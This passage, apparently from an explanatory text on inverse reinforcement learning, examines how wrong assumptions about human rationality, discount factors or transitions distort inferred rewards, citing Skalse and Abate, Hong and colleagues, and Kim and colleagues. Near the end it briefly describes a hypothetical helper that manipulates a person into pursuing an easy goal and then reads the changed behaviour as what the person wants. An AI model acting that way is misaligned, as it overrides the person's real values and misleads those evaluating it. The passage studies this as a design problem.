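*Human irrationality* includes a similar case on a grid. The simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a more distant one. A learner that assumes noisy optimality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

### Which errors a model tolerates

A wrong temperature does less harm because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that it is the only error the maximum-entropy model can contain if the learned reward must always rank all policies correctly.

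A learner can rank options in the wrong order if it confuses two standard models of noisy choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses as in the rival model of the taxi drivers, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In the earlier example of three routes, suppose the lone route is worth 0.3 less than each of the others. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes it 43% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, the lone route would be taken only a third of the time if all the routes were equally good, so a learner that assumes this model infers that the lone route is better than the others by 0.39, even though the driver chooses the other branch more often.

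The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust to errors about how the demonstrator behaves. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner which assumes this model will find a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, any error in that assumption can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Under all three models, the learner needs the correct discount factor and transition probabilities.

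### How far a small error can mislead

These results treat a learned reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is. They compare two rewards after removing shaping, redistribution among next states and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs. The bonuses of 1.54 and 2.77 differ only in scale, so their distance by this measure is 0.

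But if rewards are unrestricted, even the smallest error in the discount factor rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 in any environment where actions have different effects. In the two-state example, suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.49. One reward function that fits the record exactly gives a reward of about 277 for going from A to B and a penalty of about 137 for going back. At a discount factor of 0.49, the future consequences offset these large values, and the resulting policy matches the expert's. At 0.5 they don't quite offset them, and the agent heads for B only 20% of the time.

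Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect if rewards can depend on the next state. In a grid example by Skalse and Abate, the demonstrator can slip, so an attempt to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. If the corresponding leftward moves get the negatives of these values and moves straight up or down get 0, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the slippery grid. In a grid without slipping, the first favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

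A tiny error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. In the two-state example, a person with a bonus of 0.001 for B goes there 50.01% of the time, and a person with a penalty of 0.001 goes there 49.99% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because a reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms that don't affect behaviour.

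These worst cases involve people who are nearly indifferent between their options or rewards that nearly cancel. In the two-state example, an error of 0.01 in the expert's observed probability of heading for B changes the inferred bonus for B only from 2.77 to 2.65 or 2.90. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the restricted set contains the true reward.

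### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a worst case. With continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost as the assumed model does in every state, but whose demonstrations lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

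In the simplest example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and only one choice is recorded. If the reward parameter θ is below 0.001, the person is vastly more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny window around the recorded one. For any other θ, the person follows the model. The window can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's, but someone who knew about the window would take the recorded choice as strong evidence that θ is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because a real person's biases would not favour the exact actions that happened to be recorded.

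Their main theorem excludes such cases. It assumes that exactly one reward parameter fits best and that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least a constant c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is between the person's policy and the model's policy for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. As the model improves, the bound on the error shrinks.

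We can check this in the two-state example. If the bonus θ can be anything from 0 to 2.77, c is 0.04. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would predict that a person with the true reward heads for B 92% of the time instead of 80%. The divergence is 0.078, which gives a bound of 3.9 on the squared error. The actual squared error is (2.77 − 1.54)² = 1.5.

The guarantee disappears if the reward can include shaping terms, because adding them does not change the likelihood, so c is zero. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best reward fails in most real problems, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. Their results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues because the two sets of results apply to learners with different amounts of prior knowledge about the reward.

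The experiments by Hong and colleagues also assumed a lot of prior knowledge. In three small grids, a waypoint had a smaller, known reward, and the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal. The simulated people were too impatient or underestimated how often their moves would fail. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots had wrong beliefs about the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

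Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, mixed it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions, and used the mixture as the learner's model. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the human policy's share increased. This is encouraging, but the improved models moved directly towards the policy that had generated the data. Researchers who don't already have that policy may improve their model in one respect while making it worse in another.

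### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

Kim and colleagues' method needs only an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, so the learner does not have to model how people make mistakes.

Suppose the bonus for B in the two-state example lies between −2.77 and 2.77, and the demonstrator's reward per unit of discounted time is at most 0.277 below the best possible. The demonstrator spends 0.8 of its time in B, while an optimal agent would spend 0.9 there if the bonus were positive and 0.4 if it were negative. The limit therefore allows any bonus from −0.69 to 2.77. It rules out −2.77, under which the demonstrator would fall short by 1.11, so here the limit acts as a normative assumption. Choosing the allowed bonus under which the demonstrator beats a coin-tosser by the most then gives 2.77. A limit of zero would leave only a bonus of 0, which means no preference between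 the two states.

Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards become accurate if the limits are tight and some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The rewards can also be accurate when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' records together rule out every badly wrong reward. Both results require the limits to be true.

Besides the test in which each demonstrator knew a different shortcut through a grid, another test added demonstrators who each knew one more shortcut than the last. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy scored 0.428 below the best score under the learned reward, and with all 20 the shortfall was 0.002. For a maximum-entropy fit, the shortfall fell from 0.594 to 0.330 over the same range.

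They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote dummy calls for the other four. The learned score ranked the correct answer above an almost correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with five. The maximum-entropy method learned to reward common mistakes and averaged 32.3%, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

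### Inferring what people value

The choice of planner matters a great deal if a system is supposed to do better than the person, but little if it only has to imitate them in a familiar environment. For example, a pilot who keeps crashing short of a landing pad wants help reaching it, but a system that treats the crashes as skilled flying would infer the wrong location for the pad.

Hong and colleagues' results are encouraging for cases where we already know most of the reward and understand the likely mistakes. Psychologists have documented many human biases, and a model that includes them can be useful without being perfect. The sceptics' case is stronger for human values in general. Nobody has an agreed list of features for building a reward that covers a whole life, and without restrictions on the reward the guarantees no longer hold. The test with real people involved only 10 players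 of one game, and the unknown part of the reward was a single number.

A system that acts on what it infers may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that can manipulate a person into pursuing something easy to achieve. If the helper treats the new behaviour as rational, it may conclude that the person now has what they want. In their framework, we can instead say that the person's reward stayed the same and the helper damaged the planner. The behaviour fits both descriptions, so the designer must decide in advance which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

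Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward. These precautions reduce the harm from assuming the wrong planner, although they don't identify which planner the demonstrator used.
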